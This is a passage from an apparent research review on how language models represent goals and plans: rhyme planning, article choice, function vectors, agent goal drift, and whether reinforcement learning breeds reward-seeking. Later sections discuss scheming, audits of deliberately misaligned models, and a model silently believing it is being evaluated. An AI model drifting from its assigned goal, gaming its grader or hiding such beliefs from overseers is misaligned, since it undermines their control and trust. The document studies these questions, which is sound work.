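A failed edit is more informative if researchers also have a positive control, which shows that the same kind of edit can change the same model's behaviour when it should. Okcu and colleagues had no steering direction known to do this in GPT-OSS-20B, and they say their results don't show that the information is unused. Until someone finds one, we can't tell whether the 3.6% reflects information the model doesn't use or an editing method too weak to reveal its use.

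### People who know the rule and don't follow it

People can also understand and remember an instruction but fail to act on it. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) called this goal neglect in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*. It is extremely common after frontal lobe damage, but it also occurs in healthy people, especially when a task is new, has several requirements at once and gives little feedback about errors.

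Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, gave 88 people two tasks, each with five rules for responding to pictures. Participants could start only after describing every rule correctly. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if someone responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials that called for it. This happened 28% of the time, and in 65% of those cases the person could still state the rule correctly at the end.

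Extra instructions make neglect more likely even when people never need them. Bhandari and Duncan (2014), in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*, describe an earlier experiment in which two groups did the same task, but one had also learned the rules for a second task. That group neglected the first task's rules more often, even though it knew the second task wouldn't come up. In their own experiments, Bhandari and Duncan found that extra rules increased neglect only when they belonged to the same part of the task. The neglect developed over the first few trials, as people began turning the instructions into behaviour.

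ACT-R suggests an explanation. A question about a rule is a strong cue for retrieving it, while the picture on the screen may be too weak a cue to retrieve it in time. If so, a person can have a goal in memory, and report it when asked, without the goal being active when they have to act.

The language model's collisions with walls only loosely resemble the people's errors, because the model failed to use a fact about the grid, while the people failed to follow an instruction. Okcu and colleagues also asked their questions in a separate run, so a question may have led the model to work out something it hadn't worked out when it chose its move.

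A closer test would add rules the model never needs and check whether it breaks the relevant rules more often while a probe can still decode those relevant rules. The grids with a useless key came close, because the prompt explained how to open doors that weren't there. But the key was also on the board, so the results can't separate the effect of an extra rule from that of an extra object.

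## Whether earlier steps are chosen for the end: planning in language models

The language model in the grid worlds picked one move at a time, so those experiments mostly tested whether a represented goal affected the next move. If a network used subgoals as Soar does, its representation of an end should also influence which steps it takes to get there.

Text is convenient for testing whether earlier steps are chosen for the end, because language models write one token at a time and the right choice of an early word sometimes depends on a later one. For example, a writer who is about to say "accountant" has to write "an" first, not "a".

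In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) distinguish two parts of planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this is only forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if it does both.

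### Predictable words without a plan

Several earlier studies took a probe's success at predicting future words as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many words ahead in a model that only wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though writing that sequence takes no planning.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested a less artificial case, in which they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. Before the model wrote anything, a probe used the activations at the prompt's last token to predict which of four common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at almost every layer. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other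 prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually kept its original one.

The failed edit is weak evidence by itself, because the model could still read the rest of the story from the other tokens. The sentences are stronger evidence. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but many animals can be small and curious, so the words before "fox" don't seem to have been chosen to lead to it.

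The first design in *Before the Choice* (2026) had a simpler flaw. The probe's target was the final state of a path that the model didn't take. In all 300 pilot problems, that state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a system could identify it by reading the rewards.

### The rabbit couplet

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to write a second line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." They wanted to know whether the model chose the rhyme before writing the line or only when it reached the end.

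Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to break Haiku's activations into features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each tends to respond to one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. They can also draw a feature circuit, which maps how active features strengthen one another to produce the model's next word. They check the map by turning features up or down.

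At the line break, before Haiku had written the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Haiku then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features also strengthened features associated with comparisons, which helped produce "like". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Suppressing those features also removed the comparison, so this example shows backward as well as forward planning.

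Lindsey and colleagues also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. Haiku led up to "green" with a meadow in a poem about moonlight, and with shelves full of vibrant stories in a poem about books. The 70% figure covers only how the lines ended, and some led up to the word poorly, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a limerick about a chatbot.

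"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports finding features for a planned word in only about half of the poems examined. The method may have missed some features, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, which have between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. They began with a task that needs planning only one word ahead. The model reads a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "a" or "an" to come next, before naming the thing described.

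Of the 458 descriptions, 353 required "a", so a model could score 77% by always choosing it, as the two smallest models did. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them.

The small models could often compute a later word but didn't use it to choose an earlier one. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, even the weaker models usually gave the expected noun. On a similar task about counting animals, small models computed that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog".

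In the 14-billion model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and strengthened features that favour "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested these planning features in two ways:

- When the model had chosen correctly, they switched the planning features off. It became less likely to choose "an" where "an" was right, but its choices of "a" barely changed.
- When the model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the planning features by five. It became much more likely to choose "an" where it should have. Boosting randomly selected features didn't help.

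The boost also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Far fewer planning features were active when those models got an "an" case wrong, so they seem to have the mechanism but not use it reliably.

The effect appears only for "an" because "a" is the default. A model can write "a" without representing the noun that follows, and needs to represent it only when "a" would be wrong. Similarly, the supervisory system in Norman and Shallice's theory intervenes when a habitual action would be wrong.

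A less interesting explanation is that the "accountant" feature might directly raise the probability of "an", just because the two often occur together. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker than before, so most of the original effect must pass through intermediate features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but they argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they found the same mechanism.

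The result doesn't extend to every language tested. In Spanish, the models had few planning features for choosing between "el" and "la", and changing those features had little effect. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that suits the noun after it, much as English speakers say "two loaves of bread". Swapping the planning features between ten sentences produced the expected measure word up to 52% of the time.

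### A new rhyme at the end of the same line

With couplets, by contrast, the feature circuits mostly showed the 14-billion-parameter model starting the second line without a particular ending planned, though it produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. Near the end of the line, features that signal an approaching line ending caused it to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line.

At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is decent evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line changed too, but that doesn't show they changed to suit the new rhyme.

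To find out, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce that rhyme from either line, so the steered line was no better than the original at leading to it.

They did find some planning over short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". They also used features like this to steer the models while the models continued children's stories. In the largest model, about 10% of the continuations contained the feature's word, made sense up to that point, and led up to the word in a way that suited it.

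### Where the rhyme is stored

If a model chooses its rhyme before starting the second line, that choice should be stored somewhere. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for it in 14 models from the Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. They trained probes on the line break to predict the word that would end the next line. These probes did much better than probes for words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, and the signal was stronger in larger models.

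They then used activation patching. When a first line ended in "fright", for example, they replaced its activations with those from a version ending in "fear" and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often this worked when they patched every layer at one position. Each figure comes from 100 completions of just five pairs of lines.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
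|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information stored at the line break. In the other models, a probe could read the rhyme there, but changing it had almost no effect. Patching the rhyme word worked in the same models, so it serves as a positive control. This makes the result a clear case of a model not using information that a probe can find.

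In Gemma-3-27B, the influence on the coming rhyme moved from the rhyme word to the line break about halfway through the network. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another. Changing what these heads copied from the rhyme word made the model produce the other rhyme 57% of the time, while changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

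The models that don't use the line break may not store a choice of rhyme. The first line stays in the input, so they can read its last word whenever they produce a rhyme, as the Sokoban network seemed to read its targets afresh from the board. Patching the rhyme word would then change the request rather than a plan. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the experiment tests only forward planning, because Ma and Rui measured which rhyme the model produced and not whether the line led up to it.

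### Planning in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wanted criteria that would work for any task. They say that a model is planning for a later word if it has a feature that meets two requirements:

1. The feature makes the later word more likely.
2. Suppressing the feature early changes the next word and at least one word in between, and the later word no longer appears.

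If the feature matters only immediately before the later word, they call it improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the later word was already in the prompt or if suppressing the feature made the output nonsensical.

They applied this to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights. The model completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. So Gemma improvised the rhyme instead of planning it as Haiku had.

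The researchers tested 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second element. After "sorted(marks", the model wrote a comma, which leaves room for an instruction about what to sort by. When the researchers suppressed features for the "1" that appears later in that instruction, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

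Another example is less convincing. The model had to write a formula for the tetrahedral numbers, and the plan involved the "2" in one of the formula's factors. Nainani and colleagues traced this plan to a feature on the word "find" in the instructions. The model reads from left to right, so at "find" it had not yet read what kind of number to find. The feature may well have affected the output, but it couldn't have been a plan for this formula. The criteria therefore seem too easy to meet, since they require the words in between to change but not to lead to the end any better.

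The base model, which had no instruction tuning (extra training in following requests), solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign gave the right answer. Nainani and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mostly helps a model choose between plans it can already form.

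### Why the studies disagree

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen3 models, and found backward planning in all of them. Their conclusion was much more positive than Hanna and Ameisen's.

| Study | Models | Test of whether the line leads up to the rhyme | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Change the planned word and see how the line changes | Yes, in selected examples |
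| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | Complete the line again, still steering towards the new rhyme | Little or none |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Complete the line again, without the first line | Yes, in every model |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | None | Not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppress the planned word early and see whether the line changes | No, for one couplet |

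Differences between the tests can explain the disagreement over Qwen, but the choice of model can't. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line as well as the last word, then asked the model to finish what was left. The model had no sign that the text was part of a rhyme, but it still produced a word with the intended sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, which pushed the model strongly towards the new rhyme whichever line it was completing. They could easily have missed a slight bias towards the rhyme in the words of the line itself.

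The lean may also come from the last few words. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, steering changed the end of a line from "every trick" to "sun and rain", and "sun and" is enough to suggest "rain". In Gemma2 9B, they found two attention heads that carry much of the rhyme information and usually affect the output only towards the end of the line. This fits the short phrases Hanna and Ameisen found. Both studies are therefore compatible with models that prepare only the last few words of a line for its rhyme.

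Maar and colleagues also found that steering a model towards a different answer changed its use of "a" and "an" in all 23 models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they made each steering vector by subtracting average activations for one answer from those for another. A vector for going from "eye" to "heart" could therefore make "a" more likely directly. Hanna and Ameisen held the other features fixed in their test to rule out this shortcut.

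Size affects planning within a model family, but it doesn't determine whether a model plans. Llama-3.1-70B did not use the line break for planning, whereas Maar and colleagues could steer the much smaller Gemma2 9B there. Planning also depends on the task. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model planned ahead when choosing a grammatical article but hardly at all when writing a couplet.

The type of training may also affect whether a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model learning to predict existing text always sees the correct next word, even after it guesses wrong. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't make the noun any harder to predict. Ruh and colleagues made the same criticism of how Botvinick and Plaut trained their coffee-making network. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from the words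 it actually produced, so this training may favor planning more strongly.

### Results from stronger models

Most of these models were small or old by late 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot couplet test on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. They trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit.

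They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and used the difference between the two rebuilt activations to steer Opus. The steering worked about half the time, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This is good evidence of forward planning, but that line differs from the original by only two words, so it reveals little about backward planning. Some results were incoherent, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions can also include false details, so the steering test was necessary.

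Models' behaviour offers further hints of planning. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), a model had to write a sentence of a set length that ended in a given word. It almost always got the length exactly right for targets below 11 words, and at 24 words its median error was still less than four. The model probably chose earlier words to fit the ending, though the prompt supplied that ending. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measured how many steps models could plan without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.4 managed five, or seven after seeing examples, while Qwen 3-8B managed three. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that models' internal planning also had a short horizon when they reasoned in writing.

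Developers have since released stronger models than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so none of these figures is an upper limit. A model that can make only short plans without writing them down can still carry out a long written plan.

### Is a planned word a goal?

In the best examples, a planned word meets the definition of a goal representation. Haiku's "rabbit" features represented a later result and steered the line towards it. In the meadow and bookshelf examples, Haiku also reached the same word by routes that suited different poems, which a fixed sequence of words could not do.

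The planned word behaves somewhat like a subgoal. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", Haiku switched to "habit", which served the same end because it also rhymes with "grab it". But when they added "green", Haiku usually wrote it even though it didn't rhyme, so nothing reliably checked that the planned word served its purpose.

A planned word is also an unusually easy outcome to bring about, because the model can always write it, whereas an agent trying to get a box onto a target has to work around walls. The "accountant" features in Qwen-3 respond to the idea of an accountant in any context, so they don't mark the word as something to aim for, and the rest of the circuit gives it that role. Goals in current versions of Soar work in a similar way.

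In an experiment that resembles moving a disc by hand in the Tower of Hanoi, Hanna and Ameisen forced the wrong article on the models and let them continue. At best, the models still wrote the expected noun 30–40% of the time, as in "a accountant". In the animal-counting task, the largest models changed their answer to fit the grammar more often. If several dogs were left but the text already said "there is", they tended to write "1".

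The larger models changed the number to fit the step they had been given. A system committed to reporting the right number would have kept it and accepted the bad grammar, or rephrased the sentence. For couplets, researchers could insert an awkward word halfway through the second line and see whether the model still ends on "rabbit", switches to another rhyme or stops rhyming.

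## Where a language model keeps its goals: text, activations or weights

When Claude 3.5 Haiku planned to end a line on "rabbit", the plan had to last for only one line of verse. A language model acting as an agent may need to keep the same assignment for hours. It could keep the assignment in the text it reads and writes, in its activations or in its weights. Cognitive architectures make a similar division between working memory and long-term rules.

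### Text as working memory

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies this division to programs that use a language model to choose actions. Production systems began as rules for rewriting strings of symbols. For example, the rule XYZ → XWZ replaces Y with W wherever Y stands between X and Z. A language model also changes a string, by adding a continuation Y to a prompt X (X → X Y), and it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Sumers and colleagues therefore describe a language model as a probabilistic production system.

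On this view, prompting methods are sequences of productions. If a model answers a question, criticises its answer and then answers again, the string grows from Q to QA, then QAC, then QACA. The weights act like the rules in Soar, and each step can use all the text before it, much as a Soar rule can use results that other rules have left in working memory.

One sentence inserted into the grid-world agent's reasoning redirected it far more often than edits to its activations did, which is consistent with this view. But models can also solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The better a model is at this, the less of its working memory an observer can read in the text.

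Soar deletes finished subgoals from its working memory, but an agent's transcript usually keeps every finished subtask and outdated goal, along with the original instruction and all actions so far. A model trained to continue text also treats those past actions as examples of what to do next.

### Agents that lose their assignment

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated investment fund to measure goal drift, an agent's departure from its assigned goal. The agent's standing instructions, given in its system prompt, were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock suited both goals. Each quarter the agent received new prices and messages, then bought and sold shares. To push it off course, the researchers added emails from unhappy investors and staff,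 and articles about rivals' success. None of these contained an instruction to change its goal.

The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent invests in suitable stocks, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

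In a harder test, the agent first had to pursue the other goal as a temporary means to its main goal, then return to the main goal. Even with the stronger prompt, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which had a temporary phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling what they already held than at choosing what to buy.

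ACT-R suggests two explanations for the drift. The main goal might decay while the agent isn't using it, or the agent might retrieve the temporary goal instead because it has used that goal more often and more recently. To test the effect of distance, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The main goal was just as far back in the text, but the agents drifted much less in almost every case, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

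In another version, the researchers kept the incoming messages from the temporary phase but replaced all the agent's replies and tool calls with a meaningless sentence. Agents with more of these replacements in their transcripts did worse when the real work resumed. The meaningless sentence didn't serve a competing goal, so this result suggests that the agents were imitating their transcripts rather than replacing one goal with another. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations between this effect and the models' original drift were not statistically significant.

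### Inheriting another agent's drift

If agents drift by imitating a transcript, a reliable agent should drift when it continues an unreliable agent's transcript. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the same simulation with models from 2025. On their own, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters with almost no drift. When each model instead continued a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several of them drifted too.

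Menon and colleagues also changed the goal directly. After the agent had spent 15 quarters maximising profits, they rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. This applies retargeting to text. If the prompt works like a goal entry in Soar, overwriting it should redirect the agent at once. In another test, a user message contradicted the system prompt from the start.

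| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | After the system prompt changed | When a user message contradicted the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the assigned goal | Switched to the new goal | Always followed the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Drifted | Switched to the new goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted | Kept the old goal | Often followed the system prompt |
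| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Drifted somewhat | Kept the old goal | Mostly followed the user |

For GPT-5.1 and Gemini, the goal sentence worked much like an entry in working memory. For Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15 quarters of buying profitable stocks influenced behavior more than the goal sentence did, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the new goal when it could reason before acting. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models that kept the old goal had failed to detect the change or had detected it and continued as before. Either way, someone who read only the current system prompt would have been wrong about what those agents would do.

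As the last column shows, Qwen3 was among the better models at putting the system prompt above the user's message, but it still drifted when it had to continue from a bad transcript. Giving the right instruction priority is evidently a separate ability from continuing to follow it after a long record of contrary actions.

Some agents lost the goal and others failed to act on it. In the 2025 experiments, the models that drifted most were the most likely to name the wrong goal when asked. Several newer models identified the right goal after the temporary phase and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks. This looks like the goal neglect that psychologists find in people. An unclear prompt may explain part of it, because GPT-5 mini stopped drifting when Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included stocks already held. Their early results from a simulated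 emergency room suggest that the effect of an inherited transcript depends heavily on the setting.

### A vector that sets the task

To act on text, a model has to compute something from it, and in 2023 two groups found a compact form of what it computes. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as "hot: cold, tall: short". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that a model often behaves as if it had compressed the examples into a single vector, which then controls how it answers the next question. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to a small set of attention heads. Their method has four steps:

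1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Take the heads with the largest effects across all tasks and add up their average outputs for the task of interest.

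The sum is the function vector. Todd and colleagues used only 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They then added the vector to the activations at the last token of prompts that didn't demonstrate the task. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, including finding antonyms, naming capital cities and translating into French.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
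|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model could already answer after ten proper examples, so the vector triggers an ability the model already has. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word x, it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

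The task information is probably available in more than one set of heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads without patching, by how far their output during a task departs from their usual average. In one comparison, only two of its ten heads matched those chosen by the earlier method, but its vectors performed slightly better, with an accuracy of 0.37 against 0.27.

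### An outcome or a procedure?

A function vector meets two of the requirements for a goal representation, because it guides behaviour and researchers can move it from one prompt to another. It is less clear that the vector stands for an outcome. Todd and colleagues compare it to a reference to a function in a computer program, and write that it "triggers the execution of a specific procedure". In Soar's terms, this is closer to selecting an operator than to setting a goal.

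Some of their evidence does suggest that the vectors contain information about results. When they translated the vector for capital cities directly into words, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. But a list of suitable answers isn't enough to make a vector work. They built a new antonym vector to match the original's 100 most likely words, and it produced antonyms only 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original. The original vector's effect fell sharply when they added it in late layers, which suggests that it starts a computation the later layers carry out.

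*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector might act much like one condensed example. An example such as "hot: cold" shows what to do with a word but not what the answer is for.

Function vectors can sometimes be combined, as Abel and Ho expect of goals. Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the vector for copying the last item and subtracted the one for copying the first. With the resulting vector, the model should name the capital of the last country. It did so 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples. The same arithmetic for translating the last word into French worked only 6% of the time. Combining vectors this way is therefore unreliable, and it joins two operations rather than producing a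 new way to reach a result.

These tasks can't show whether a vector represents a procedure or its result, because the answer is a single word and no intermediate steps separate the two. A better experiment would take a vector from runs in which an agent reaches a particular result by one method, then add it in runs where that method is impossible. If the vector represents the result, the agent should look for another method. If it represents the procedure, the agent should attempt the blocked method or do nothing useful.

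### Task states that come and go

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied when these vectors form. They gave Google's Gemma 3 models prompts laid out as questions and answers. Once the prompt contained a full example, a probe could use the activations at almost any formatting token to identify which of 14 tasks the model was doing. The researchers then copied activations from each of these tokens into a prompt with no examples. In most tasks, only the activations from the colon just before the answer made the model perform the task.

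The model therefore has a lasting signal that identifies the task and a brief state that can start it. A researcher who probed the lasting signal might think they had found the goal, then patch at the wrong moment, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that the goal had no influence. In ACT-R, a suspended goal likewise has no effect until the system retrieves it. The language model differs in that a probe can identify the task throughout.

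The brief state may also cover only part of the assignment. When a prompt asked for several different operations in a row, the state at the colon supported only the first. States for the later operations formed at the commas before their answers, although patching the commas alone didn't fully restore those operations. On two counting tasks, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples themselves produced, even after 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks need information spread over several tokens or layers, which patching one token at one layer would miss.

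Steering that sets a model's task only at the start may therefore not last through a long job. Li and colleagues recommend restoring the state at the boundaries between subtasks, which is also where Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network was most likely to make errors.

### Objectives that exist only as dispositions

An objective that a language model acquires in training may not appear in any prompt, and it may be absent from the activations most of the time. It could be implicit in the weights, as the Sokoban network's goal was. The objective would then be a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Soar's learned rules are also dispositions, since chunking can preserve a response without the goal that first produced it.

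Researchers can practise looking for such an objective by training a model to be misaligned and asking investigators to find out what is wrong with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this exercise with AI agents as the investigators. Some agents could read verbal descriptions of the model's activations, the same kind that revealed Opus's planned rhyme. These agents outperformed those with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. That matters because the data might give the answer away, and an outside auditor may not have access to it.

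The success shows that investigators could read traces of at least one trained-in fault in the activations. It is weaker evidence about objectives that arise by accident, because this fault was planted deliberately, whereas ordinary training might leave a looser collection of tendencies with no single description. The same method also revealed something nobody had planted, which was that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being evaluated without writing this down. But a belief about the present situation is likely to be active when it matters, while a dormant disposition might not be.

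### One objective or many dispositions

In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed system has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-pursuing engine" made up of its knowledge, reasoning and skills. Changing the goal in the slot redirects the same engine, as in Soar. In a messy system, purposeful behaviour comes from a tangle of impulses and rules of thumb triggered by particular situations. Carlsmith regards these as ends of a spectrum, with people somewhere in the middle, and says he is not fully clear about the distinction.

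Carlsmith illustrates the messy case, in which values and abilities are mixed together, with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants the wages to give to animal charities. Fred enjoys the work. They are equally clever and strong, but Fred will probably do the job better because Bob's compassion interferes with his work. Bob can't just apply the same abilities to a different end. If a language model is like Bob, an edit that changes its goal may also change how well it works, so researchers should measure both.

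The kind of system that training produces may depend on how varied the tasks are. Carlsmith argues that training favours explicit reasoning about goals when a system must adapt to many environments, and rules of thumb when it must act quickly in a few. A bond trader with good instincts can beat one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency trading.

Recent work on reinforcement learning puts this in quantitative terms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics. It predicts how much a behaviour gains from each batch of training as

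gain = k × π × A

where k is a constant that depends on the training method, π is the share of the model's attempts that show the behaviour, and A is the behaviour's average advantage, which measures how much better those attempts score than other attempts at the same task. A behaviour can therefore spread because it was common to begin with or because it earns more reward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind of task has its own local trick, which the model uses in 20% of its attempts at that task and in no other task. The model also uses a general strategy, such as working out what the grader wants, in 5% of its attempts at every task. Each trick and the general strategy have an advantage of 1, and for simplicity the percentages stay fixed. The table shows their total gains, in units of k, over 100 batches of training split equally among the tasks.

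| Kinds of task | Each local trick | General strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 |

Training on one kind of task reinforces the trick much more than the general strategy. With ten kinds, training reinforces each trick only a tenth of the time but reinforces the general strategy throughout. If the model initially used the general strategy in 2.5% of attempts, it would take eight kinds of task instead of four for that strategy to match the tricks. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model, where enough variety can make up for reward-seeking being rare at the start.

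Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general framework for measuring the pressures that spread a trait. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favour a general tendency to pursue whatever the grader rewards, as well as the broadly good behaviour some developers hope for.

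The invented example assumes that a strategy learned on one task carries over to the rest, but it may not. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. At least for character, this fits a model with many dispositions better than a model with one objective.

The evidence on reward-seeking is also mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that it grew during one training run of o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Both results could fit the theory if o3's training was longer or more varied, but neither experiment deliberately varied either factor. The most useful next step would be to train copies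 of one model on different numbers of tasks, using equal computing power, and compare how far the resulting behaviour carries over to tasks outside the training.

A single model could have both a general strategy and local habits. Training on thousands of varied tasks might teach it to look for what earns reward, while training on certain kinds of conversation might teach it courtesy or caution only in those conversations. An audit limited to those conversations would then find the habits but miss the strategy.

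## How to tell a goal from a behavioural regularity

A model that combines one general strategy with many local habits will seem to have a goal in some tests and not in others, so researchers' conclusions depend heavily on which tests they choose. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a question that decades of experiments failed to settle. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. Psychologists' explanation was that the dogs had learned their actions made no difference. But passivity might instead be the default response to prolonged shock, which animals learn to suppress if they can end the shocks.

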